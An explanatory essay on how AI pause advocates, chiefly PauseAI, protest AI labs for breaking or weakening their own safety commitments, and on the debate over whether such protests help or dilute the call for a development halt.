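# Accusing AI companies of breaking their own promises as a protest strategy for pause advocates

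## What the labs promised and how protesters began to cite it

Pause advocates are people and groups who want companies to stop developing more powerful AI models until someone can show that such models are safe. Most of their work calls directly for that halt, but in some protests they have made a narrower complaint. They accuse one lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) of breaking, weakening or withdrawing its own safety policy or public commitment, and say it should put this right. People disagree about whether these accusations help the campaign for a pause or distract from it.

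The movement took shape in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no lab stopped. That May, Joep Meindertsma, who had put his job on hold because he was worried about AI, founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

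PauseAI has since grown into an international network in which separate national organisations, such as PauseAI US and PauseAI UK, run their own campaigns. It wants a global pause on work on the most advanced models until developers can prove that work safe and keep it under democratic control. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has written that PauseAI does not advocate unilateral pauses, in which one party stops while the rest carry on. So in practice, it is demanding a halt that governments agree on and enforce internationally.

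### Four kinds of promise

Protesters have cited four kinds of document: a founding charter, a usage policy, commitments that governments brokered, and a lab's own safety framework. For each, it is useful to know who owes what to whom, and whether anyone could have enforced the promise when the company made it.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the grandest of these texts. It states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI makes this promise to everyone, which weakens it, because the Charter names nobody who could hold the company to it.

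Any legally binding commitment was in a different document, OpenAI's articles of incorporation (the papers that legally create an organisation). OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed its original restructuring plan, argues that the articles gave the company a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In the United States, attorneys general can enforce such duties because they oversee charities.

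The Charter moved somewhat closer to law in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its working principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called this an important concession, but pointed out that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it was not. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, a second-hand summary and not a strong source, describes newer, weaker OpenAI principles that replace "we commit" with suggestions to the whole industry.

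A usage policy binds a company's customers, not the company. It sets rules for what they may do with the product, and the company enforces them. The Intercept (2024) reported that until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy forbade customers to use its models for activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. According to The Decoder, the revised version still told customers not to harm themselves or others and still mentioned weapons, but no longer mentioned the military and warfare. Such a policy gives the public no way to stop the company from rewriting it, and customers have little reason to complain when the company removes a prohibition.

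The third kind is the voluntary commitment brokered by a government, a public promise that no law required the company to make. The White House secured the first important set in July 2023 from seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the eight commitments, which include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults), protecting unreleased models against theft, and labeling AI-generated audio and video. The sixth commitment, which matters most for later protests, is to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". Those reports should include the safety evaluations the company conducted.

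The commitments that mention particular models are limited in scope. In the July text, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. A critic who accuses a company of a breach therefore has to say which model the company released and what it was more powerful than.

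The White House acknowledged that the commitments were not law. The preamble, reprinted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies wrote that they intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. An Associated Press report, carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that the text did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Voluntary measures carry no penalties, and two years later *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, confirmed that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

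The second set came out of the AI Seoul Summit. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had obtained safety commitments from 16 companies, among them firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Google signed. These are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, and since two of the three protests described below rest on them, the wording is worth some attention. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives eight numbered paragraphs, of which four bear most on the protests:

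- Paragraph I commits the companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, by independent testers or their home governments for instance, "as appropriate".
- Paragraph IV requires a procedure for the case where a model crosses a danger threshold that the company has set in advance. In the extreme case the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
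- Paragraph VII promises public transparency about all this, except where it would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
- Paragraph VIII commits the companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks.

The signatories made these promises in front of two governments, which gives them more weight than a corporate blog post. But the text describes the promises as voluntary and specifies no penalty and no one to judge compliance. The companies reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explained the changes publicly. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", an omission that came to matter in 2025.

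The last kind of document is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Both predate the Seoul summit, where the signatories undertook to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. From then on, they had at least a moral obligation to governments to have a framework. But each lab writes its own, decides whether its models have crossed the thresholds in it, and can change those thresholds, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026. This is close to pure self-regulation, and no outside body could enforce the frameworks when the labs first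 published them.

### Three protests about promises

The first of the three took place on 12 February 2024 outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. PauseAI US and a smaller group called No AGI scheduled it for 4:30 to 6 p.m., when employees would be leaving work. The groups' notice for the event, PauseAI (2024), listed a parallel gathering in the UK. It noted that OpenAI had removed the military language from its usage policy on 10 January without an announcement, and that TIME had reported a week later that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and accept no military clients.

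They also demanded much more than that. Elmore told VentureBeat at the protest that her group wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Sam Kirchner, the head of No AGI, did not want anyone to build AGI, even if it was safe. Both groups called on OpenAI's engineers to stop working on it.

Elmore explained in a forum post the next day how the two levels of demand fitted together. She had planned a general protest against OpenAI about a month and a half ahead. When the story of the usage policy broke, the organisers made reversing the change their "small ask", the limited demand that one protest makes. A small ask is usually tied to something in the news, and it goes into the press release. The "big ask" is the movement's lasting demand. Elmore wrote that it "is always 'Pause AI'", and that most onlookers never learn of anything else. So even at the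 first of these protests, the organisers added the complaint about a policy change to an event they would have held anyway.

The press release misidentified the kind of document OpenAI had changed. Elmore had been quoting from the Charter while she drafted, and she began to call the usage policy the "charter" as well. When she noticed, she corrected the materials she could find and told the protesters' group chat that changing a usage policy was much less serious than changing the charter. One participant thought the correction was insufficient, and the resulting argument about honesty in protest continued after the event.

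Sixteen months later PauseAI turned to Google. On 25 March 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, to the public without a safety report. Some weeks later it published a short model card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 30 June 2025 PauseAI supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London offices and staged a mock trial of the company for breaking its promises. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* alleged that Google had broken the commitments it signed in Seoul by releasing the model with no account of external testing and then declining to tell journalists whether governments had been involved. PauseAI also alleged, more cautiously, that Google had violated the White House commitments "at least in spirit".

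The protest made three requests of Google DeepMind:

1. Define "deployment" clearly and in line with common understanding, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for when safety evaluation reports will come out for all future models.
3. State unambiguously, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties take part in testing, and exactly when they do their testing.

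The first request concerns the meaning of "deployment", which the Seoul text left undefined. Google had labelled the March version of the model "experimental", and if an experimental release is not a deployment, the duty to assess risks before deploying does not yet apply. The other two requests ask for dates and names where the Seoul commitments have "as appropriate" and "if at all". All three would hold Google to a stricter standard than the literal text, even though PauseAI presented them as a plea for the company to keep its existing promises. The same announcement said that the group's "ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development", so PauseAI was again making small requests in pursuit of a larger one.

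The third event was an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI UK published on 29 August 2025 with the signatures of British parliamentarians. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune that day, reported 60 signatories, and the letter's page now lists 63. They come from more than ten parties and sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. PauseAI's volunteers had gathered support by emailing their own MPs.

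PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, citing paragraph VIII. It complains that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then repeats the three requests from June word for word. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

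Unlike the earlier protests, the parliamentarians' letter does not ask for a pause. It mentions that leading researchers put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% or more, and it refers to "immediate, serious action", but the 63 signatories endorsed only the small ask. The letter therefore does not show that they support a moratorium.

### Marches for a pause, 2023 to 2026

Protests that asked for a halt outright went on before, between and after these three events. Some of the people involved were the same.

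- November 2023: PauseAI protested outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- May 2024: Three months after the protest over the Pentagon, PauseAI coordinated demonstrations in thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit.
- February 2025: It organised a larger round for the AI summit in France, adding Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.
- September 2025: Three days after the parliamentarians' letter, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet followed outside Google DeepMind in London. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. A promise by a lab to stop on those terms is a conditional pause.
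- March 2026: Stop the AI Race, a group that Trazzi helps to organise, marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports the demand that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing, and similar demands at the other two. Members of PauseAI took part.
- 17 September 2026: Protesters marched from OpenAI past Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. As Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes it, the organisers wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, and a global treaty to limit what advanced AI can do.
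- 19 November 2026: Protests took place in several locations on the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* also reports on Elliot Callender, who stopped eating a few days later. He wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement, the use of a model to improve itself over and over, and to lobby for a bilateral AI treaty.
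- 2 December 2026: Callender reached the tenth day of his strike, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

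## The case for protesting about broken promises

None of the organisers of the protests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered them as a substitute for demanding a pause. In Elmore's account of the 2024 protest, the small ask gives reporters a reason to cover the protest this week, while the big ask is still a pause. On this view the small ask doesn't have to be worth much in itself, and Elmore went ahead even after realising that OpenAI's change was less serious than she had thought.

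PauseAI's message for its 2025 Google DeepMind protest was "Stick to your commitments", and it described its request as "just that Google honour the promises they've already made". A moratorium remained the ultimate goal, but PauseAI said the one thing it needed right now was "basic accountability". So it presented the demand as worth winning for its own sake, and not only for the attention. Five arguments support that position. PauseAI makes some of them outright, and the others are implicit in how it and its allies have accused companies of breaking promises.

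### Arguing from what the company signed

Someone who demands a pause has to persuade people that frontier AI could do enormous harm, that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, that a halt would help, and that rival companies and countries could agree on one. A listener who rejects any of these claims has no reason to support the demand. Someone who accuses Google of breaking the Seoul commitments doesn't have to argue for any of them, because Google has already agreed in public that it should assess a model before deploying it and explain what part outsiders play in the assessment. The remaining dispute is mostly about facts. Google can reply that it kept the promise or that the wording means something else, but it can hardly call the standard unreasonable.

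The parliamentarians' letter uses the same method when it discusses the dangers. PauseAI and the signatories remind Hassabis that he has said AGI may arrive within five years, so he would have to disown his own forecast to dismiss their urgency.

This argument covers only what the company signed. Where PauseAI's three requests go beyond the Seoul text, PauseAI has to defend them on their merits. The case against OpenAI in 2024 was even weaker, because the protesters were holding the company to a rule it no longer claimed to follow.

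### Allies who don't want a pause

People who think a pause would be a terrible mistake can still think companies should keep their promises. This makes the pool of possible supporters much larger.

PauseAI published short statements from six of the parliamentarians who signed the letter, and their reasons differ a good deal. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, fears a race to deploy powerful systems without safeguards if leading companies treat their commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, wants to know the timeline and who the testers were. Baroness Chakrabarti thinks the public has a right to know how companies test these systems. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, objects to Big Tech being "above the commitments they make". None of the six mentions a pause, and PauseAI could recruit them without settling whether they supported one.

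The charge also had supporters outside the pause movement before PauseAI took it up. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, complained about the missing safety report in April 2025, nearly three months before the London protest. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes him on Google's repeated promises to produce such reports, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and then, in 2024, through a code of conduct that the G7 countries had adopted.

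### An event with a date

Pause advocates warn about a continuing danger and their demand stays the same, which is hard to report as news. A breach happens on a particular day, and the company's handling of it often leads to further events. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* begins on 25 March 2025, when anyone could start using Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had published no model card because it considered the release experimental. On 9 April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI. Google published the model card on 16 April and added a mention of outside testers on 28 April, without naming them.

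Each of these dates gave journalists something new to ask about, so reporters had already established much of the record when PauseAI arrived with its mock trial. This helps a small group considerably, because it would otherwise have to persuade an editor that there was a story.

Campaigners can also draw news coverage to an old breach by creating a new event. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for five months when PauseAI UK published the parliamentarians' letter. The group gave TIME the letter exclusively before publication, and the magazine covered the signatories' accusation under the headline *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

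Elmore's theory also predicts that people who come across a protest over a small ask will mostly take away the big one. Local coverage of the June protest fits this quite well. Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports the accusation about Seoul, but its headline is about the pause. By contrast, the headlines on the letter in TIME and in Nolan's Fortune report are about Google's safety promises, and neither mentions a pause. These are only a handful of headlines, but they suggest that people are more likely to take away the big ask when protesters in the street are calling for a pause than when members of the House of Lords have signed a letter that doesn't.

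### Small breaches now, large ones later

A late model card doesn't injure anyone, and PauseAI concedes that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". But it worries about later models, because AI development accelerates unpredictably and competition between the companies will intensify as the stakes grow. A company that breaks a promise without consequences while the risks are low will expect to get away with it when they are high. PauseAI therefore argues that people should now establish the norm of keeping promises, before a model could do serious damage.

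The argument is more useful for predicting bad behaviour than good. Publishing a report takes little effort, so a lab that fails to do it on time gives us reason to doubt that it would abandon an expensive training run because its safety framework required it to. But a lab that publishes every report promptly has only shown that it keeps promises that are easy to keep. Protests about model cards might get labs to publish model cards without changing much else.

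Pause advocates have a more direct reason to care about precedent, though PauseAI does not state it. Some ask the labs for a conditional pause, which can only work if each lab believes the others will stop as promised. If companies can drop public commitments without consequences, labs have little reason to believe this, and a protester who gets such a promise from a chief executive gains little. A treaty with inspectors and penalties would depend less on trust.

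### What a breach tells legislators

The last of the five arguments is about law. PauseAI wants people to hold Google accountable to "maintain the legitimacy of the international AI Safety Summits" and "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document that PauseAI linked from the parliamentarians' letter, contains the same statement, so a lawmaker who followed the link would have found a case for legislation alongside the complaint about Google.

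A government that would rather not legislate can point to voluntary commitments as a sign that it doesn't need to. That excuse is much weaker if a major signatory breaks a commitment and suffers no consequence. In the background document, PauseAI sets out month by month what it thinks Google did with commitments that nobody enforced. Ella Hughes, who organised the June protest, told the Islington Tribune that the companies needed a reminder that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide", and that they needed to be regulated.

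The appeal to the summits' legitimacy fits awkwardly with this. The Seoul commitments are worth defending if they can influence companies, at least under public pressure. But if Google's conduct proves that voluntary rules fail, the summit did not achieve very much. PauseAI can gain either way, because the commitments acquire some force if Google gives in, and the case for a law improves if it refuses. However, PauseAI cannot make both gains from the same breach, and a company that quickly puts things right removes some of the evidence for legislation.

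A broken promise also most naturally supports a different law from the one PauseAI wants. A legislator who is angry about a missing safety report has a good reason to make such reports compulsory, but the missing report doesn't require a moratorium, which is a much larger step.

### What the group gains for itself

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, writes in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that the group sometimes pushes for measures short of a pause because they make AI safer directly and because they can increase the group's influence or credibility. His example is the letter to Hassabis, which he says "helped to establish our voice in British AI policy". He says several of the MPs who signed it spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had helped to organise.

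So the letter can be useful even if it does not lead logically to a moratorium. It can introduce PauseAI UK to politicians who would have ignored a request for a moratorium, and they may listen when the group raises the subject later. This is plausible, and much lobbying works this way. But the claim is the group's own assessment of its success, in a post that asks readers for funding, so it needs some outside confirmation.

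Miller also acknowledges that this strategy could go wrong, because campaign groups often have strong short-term incentives to water down their demands. He thinks doing so would distract PauseAI UK from the most severe risks. He sees the group's name as a safeguard because it commits the group to its main demand, whatever else it asks for.

### Alinsky's fourth rule

Organisers worked out a version of this tactic long before anyone protested about AI. In *Rules for Radicals* (1971), Saul Alinsky, who organised residents of poor neighbourhoods in Chicago and other American cities, set out thirteen rules for taking power from those who hold it. The fourth is "Make the enemy live up to their own book of rules." He thought this could be deadly because no organisation can fully obey its own rules, any more than the Christian church can live up to Christianity.

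Alinsky expects the opponent to fail, and that failure gives campaigners their power. PauseAI's 2025 campaign instead assumed that Google could comply. It asked for a definition, a timetable and some names, all of which Google could have supplied in a page or two. If every organisation falls short of its own rules, as Alinsky believed, then catching one lab in a lapse shows little about whether it is worse than the rest unless we know how serious the lapse was.

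Alinsky did not think the fourth rule would work alone. He also told organisers to keep up constant pressure, to have a constructive alternative ready in case the opponent suddenly agreed, and to focus on one vulnerable target and identify it with a particular person.

PauseAI's three requests were its constructive alternative in 2025. Its choice of target also resembled one that Alinsky described. He recalled that in the 1930s the CIO, a federation of American trade unions, always attacked Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, rather than the company itself, because people cannot work up much hostility towards a corporation. PauseAI UK likewise addressed its letter to a person, Sir Demis Hassabis. People who defended the letter pointed out that Google DeepMind was the only frontier lab with its headquarters in the UK, and that it had more to lose than Meta or xAI because it had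 a better reputation for safety.

Critics of the letter had complained that Meta and xAI published far less about their tests. Alinsky expected targets to ask why organisers had singled them out, and he advised ignoring the question, though he knew it could be a good one. When he helped run a campaign against segregation in Chicago's schools, he feared the superintendent would say that the schools merely reflected segregated neighbourhoods, and that the campaigners should change those instead. He admitted that this would have been "a valid point, of sorts", and that he still shivered at the thought of it. An AI lab can similarly blame its competitors, or the race between them. A signed commitment makes this harder, because it records what the company promised to do, whatever its competitors are doing.

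PauseAI fails to meet two of Alinsky's conditions, and is probably right not to meet one of them. He insisted that once organisers had decided to act, they must treat their own side as entirely good and the other as entirely bad. He called it "political idiocy" to attack a man as a racist and then add that he was a good husband. PauseAI is much more careful. It distinguishes between commitments that Google broke in spirit and those it broke explicitly, and Elmore corrected her own press release in 2024. This care matters because a broken-promise charge is a claim of fact. A campaigner who exaggerates it gives the company an easy reply and shifts attention from the broken promise to the exaggeration.

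The shortage of pressure is a weakness. Alinsky told organisers to keep changing their tactics and to use "all events of the period", because people lose interest in anything that drags on. Elmore's advice about news pegs is much the same. PauseAI moved fairly quickly from a mock trial in June to a letter in August, but in February 2026 it was back in London marching for a pause. It also has few people. In a discussion of his post, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers gave PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked. A large company can wait for a group of that size to move on.

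### Accountability politics

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call this tactic "accountability politics", in which campaigners hold powerful actors to policies or principles those actors have already stated. They argue that even statements often dismissed as empty can be useful, because once a government has committed itself in public, well-informed campaigners can expose the gap between its words and its conduct. The government may then close the gap to save face. Their leading example is the Helsinki accords of 1975. The Soviet Union signed the accords, including the provisions on human rights, and dissidents in Moscow soon formed a group to record Soviet violations.

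For this to work, campaigners need a public commitment and good information about what the target actually does. The target must also be vulnerable, either because someone can withhold something it wants or because it cares about its reputation. Keck and Sikkink add that campaigns tend to do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when a short, clear chain of cause and effect shows who is responsible.

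The labs have made public commitments. Whether campaigners have the information to check them depends on the type of promise. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but only the company and its testers know what tests they ran, unless one of them discloses it. PauseAI's findings about Google reflect this. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, whereas it alleges an explicit violation of the promise to explain how governments take part, based only on Google's failure to answer reporters. Accountability politics is therefore well suited to promises about disclosure but much harder to use on promises about what a lab does internally with a dangerous model, which matter more for safety.

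Elmore wrote in 2023 that AI companies had little reason to agree to voluntary changes when campaigners asked, but would have more reason if a pledge improved their image with a sceptical public. A lab that advertises its caution is therefore more vulnerable to accusations of broken promises than one that has made few promises for protesters to quote.

No one can point to a person who was physically hurt because Google published a model card three weeks late. But responsibility for the broken promise is clear, because Google signed the commitments and decided when to release the model. Pause advocates cannot assign responsibility so clearly for a catastrophe that has not happened and that several companies might cause together.

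Protesters could also use this tactic to press for a pause if a lab's leader publicly committed to one. According to PauseAI (2026), the more than 300 people who marched through London in February 2026 wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Such a statement would not stop any work by itself, but if an executive made one and his company carried on regardless, protesters could accuse it of breaking a promise about the pause.

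## The case for keeping the pause as the demand

When PauseAI asks Google for a prompt safety report, it treats the report as worth having. Some people who want a halt think this gives the labs' own rules too much credit. They see voluntary safety policies as part of the problem, because a responsible-looking policy suggests that someone has found a safe way to continue. They would rather campaign only for a government-imposed halt. Other campaigners still protest against the labs, but ask them for a new promise, the conditional pause, instead of asking them to keep old ones.

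### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

The objection to self-regulation dates from the autumn of 2023, just after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), where "scaling" means building ever larger and more powerful models. In such a policy, a lab names abilities that would make a model too dangerous for the lab's current safeguards, and says it will hold back at that point until the safeguards improve. ARC Evaluations, which tests AI models, had proposed the same idea for the whole industry. The UK government had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the agenda for its Bletchley Park summit, so critics feared that governments would adopt the labs' approach instead of setting their own limits.

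Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, gives five reasons why such policies cannot deal with the risk of human extinction. The date is that of a later copy. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote the paper with Akash Wasil ahead of the 2023 summit. The reasons are:

- A lab may carry on until tests show that its model is already dangerous. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead.
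- Nobody outside the lab supervises it or punishes it for breaking its policy. The lab may even break the policy deliberately if it thinks a competitor poses an unacceptable risk.
- Nobody knows how to control the most powerful systems. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what safeguards they would need.
- A lab does not have to specify in advance what it will do if it finds a dangerous ability, such as whether it will pause or tell anyone.
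- The tests look for abilities that someone has already thought of, but people regularly discover new ones long after millions have started using a model.

Miotti overstates the lack of concrete commitments, at least in Anthropic's case, since its RSP contained a commitment to pause until the company removed it in 2026. Protesters can help with the lack of accountability by making a lab follow its own policy, but the other problems he lists (missing safeguards, unreliable tests and a reversed burden of proof) would remain even if every lab kept its word. Miotti wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any model at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international institution would be allowed to exceed the cap.

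Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, made a more technical case. He compared RSPs with ISO/IEC 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and thought they left out the most important step, deciding how much risk is acceptable and expressing it as a probability. American regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. RSPs instead base their thresholds on worrying abilities. Campos asked why a threshold should depend on a model enabling the majority of people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon, and whether it would be fine if the model enabled only 10% of them, questions that nobody can answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

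Campos also attacked the "white knight clause", which makes an exception for a lab that is worried about less careful rivals. Because every lab considers itself responsible, he thought the clause destroyed the commitment, though he was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. He did not reject these policies altogether and suggested ways to repair them. But he expected labs to lobby for a weak version and politicians to accept it, because it appeared to offer safety without slowing progress. If he was right, campaigners who insist that a lab follow its framework do not know how much risk they are asking it to take.

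Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe turned the dispute into one about honesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote about people in AI safety who privately think work on AGI should stop but campaign for something milder because they consider a stop politically impossible. They defined lying to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". Their newest example was the RSP. They claimed that many safety researchers endorsed RSPs much more loudly than they admitted to wanting a stop, which led outsiders to conclude that hardly anyone in the field wanted one. They also complained that Amodei had used the RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

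One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and their funders even held the belief that Leahy and Gabe accused them of concealing. Some people were open about their fears. *We're Not Ready*, a post from the same year about pausing and responsible scaling, described the world as "pretty far from being ready" for even early versions of models that could cause a catastrophe. Leahy and Gabe were also relying on their own conversations, which don't show how common the concealment was. Still, by the reasoning of the minimum-wage example, campaigners can ask for less than they want if they are open about the rest, preferably in front of the same audience.

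Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft its RSP, took nearly the opposite view, calling RSPs "pauses done right". He welcomed the public pressure for a pause but thought its advocates had no coherent policy. He reasoned that if they wanted a pause and not a permanent stop, they must have some condition for resuming in mind, and that they should ask for RSPs to include it.

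Under Hubinger's plan, labs would promise to stop scaling when a model reached certain abilities, and to resume only when they had met specific targets for safety and security. The policies would openly leave the targets blank for models that might be able to take over from humans, because nobody yet knew what test could show such a model was safe. Governments would then turn the policies into law. If researchers still could not understand the models well enough when labs reached that level, the labs would have to stop. Hubinger thought this had a better chance than an immediate pause because companies and governments give up hypothetical future gains more readily than present ones. He also thought that early successes would lead to later ones, and that governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry has accepted a standard.

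A commenter defending the Future of Life Institute's letter replied that a company which pauses until it believes things are safe still faces competitive pressure not to pause and, if it does, to resume quickly. The commenter concluded that limits had to come from outside the company. Anthropic's removal of its commitment fits this worry.

But Hubinger's plan would also need people to object when a lab weakened its policy. He thought public support could decide whether RSPs succeeded or failed, and he wanted advocates to press the labs for stricter ones. Protesting a weakened RSP is therefore part of the campaign for a pause if an RSP can become a legally binding pause, but otherwise the protesters are defending a policy that helps the labs continue.

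Stop AI, a group whose founders include Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, demands that governments permanently ban AGI and shut down every project to build it, including OpenAI. In a press release for a protest outside OpenAI's offices, Stop AI (2025) argued that nobody should build a system smarter than all of humanity, because no experiment could prove that it would stay safe for ever. Someone who believes this has little reason to care whether a lab met its own safety thresholds. Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a full stop but considered it unrealistic for the time being. He thought the best way to get one was still through RSPs, with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

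### Does asking a lab to keep a promise endorse it?

These writers were arguing about policy and not about protests at Google, but their objections suggest an argument against such protests:

1. When protesters tell a lab how to put something right, onlookers will conclude that the protesters would be satisfied if the lab did it.
2. The labs' promises allow them to keep developing more powerful models, provided that they run tests, publish reports and follow their own procedures.
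3. So when protesters ask a lab to keep its promises, onlookers will conclude that the protesters would accept further development on those terms.
4. Pause advocates would not accept it.
5. The protest therefore misleads people about what pause advocates want, and makes a halt seem less necessary.

People can condemn a breach without approving of the rule. A pacifist can accuse an army of breaking the laws of war without thinking that a lawful war would be fine, because the point is that the army has failed even by a standard it accepts. PauseAI can say the same about Google. But the argument is about what onlookers will conclude, and someone who hears only that Google published a report late may well assume that the protesters just wanted the report.

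Organisers have a good deal of control over whether a protest about broken promises also conveys the risk of extinction. At the June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind, according to a PauseAI organiser, the signs, the speeches and the comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care about Google's commitments. The organiser still called the event a compromise, reasoning that whether Google kept the Seoul commitments would probably not decide humanity's survival, but that breaking them was bad and was happening now.

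This organiser had once been more optimistic about indirect appeals. They expected people who joined over some other complaint to come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral case. But PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to generative AI in art and gained no supporters. The organiser concluded that PauseAI could protest about specific things but should always connect them to extinction. This is one person's recollection, and copyright is a different grievance from a broken safety promise, but the episode casts doubt on the idea that people recruited for a smaller cause will later embrace the larger one.

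PauseAI passes Leahy and Gabe's honesty test for the June protest because it also announced that its ultimate goal was a moratorium. The letter to Hassabis is harder to judge. The parliamentarians who signed it may not want a pause, in which case they hid nothing. But someone could read the signatories' requests to Google without learning what PauseAI UK wants from governments.

Miller counts on PauseAI UK's name to guard against the temptation to water down its demands. The name helps because anyone who knows that PauseAI UK organised the letter can guess what else it wants, but it does not help someone who reads only a headline about Google. The name also does not determine how the group spends its time. PauseAI UK has campaigned for a law on liability for harm from AI and for amendments to a cybersecurity bill, neither of which would halt development.

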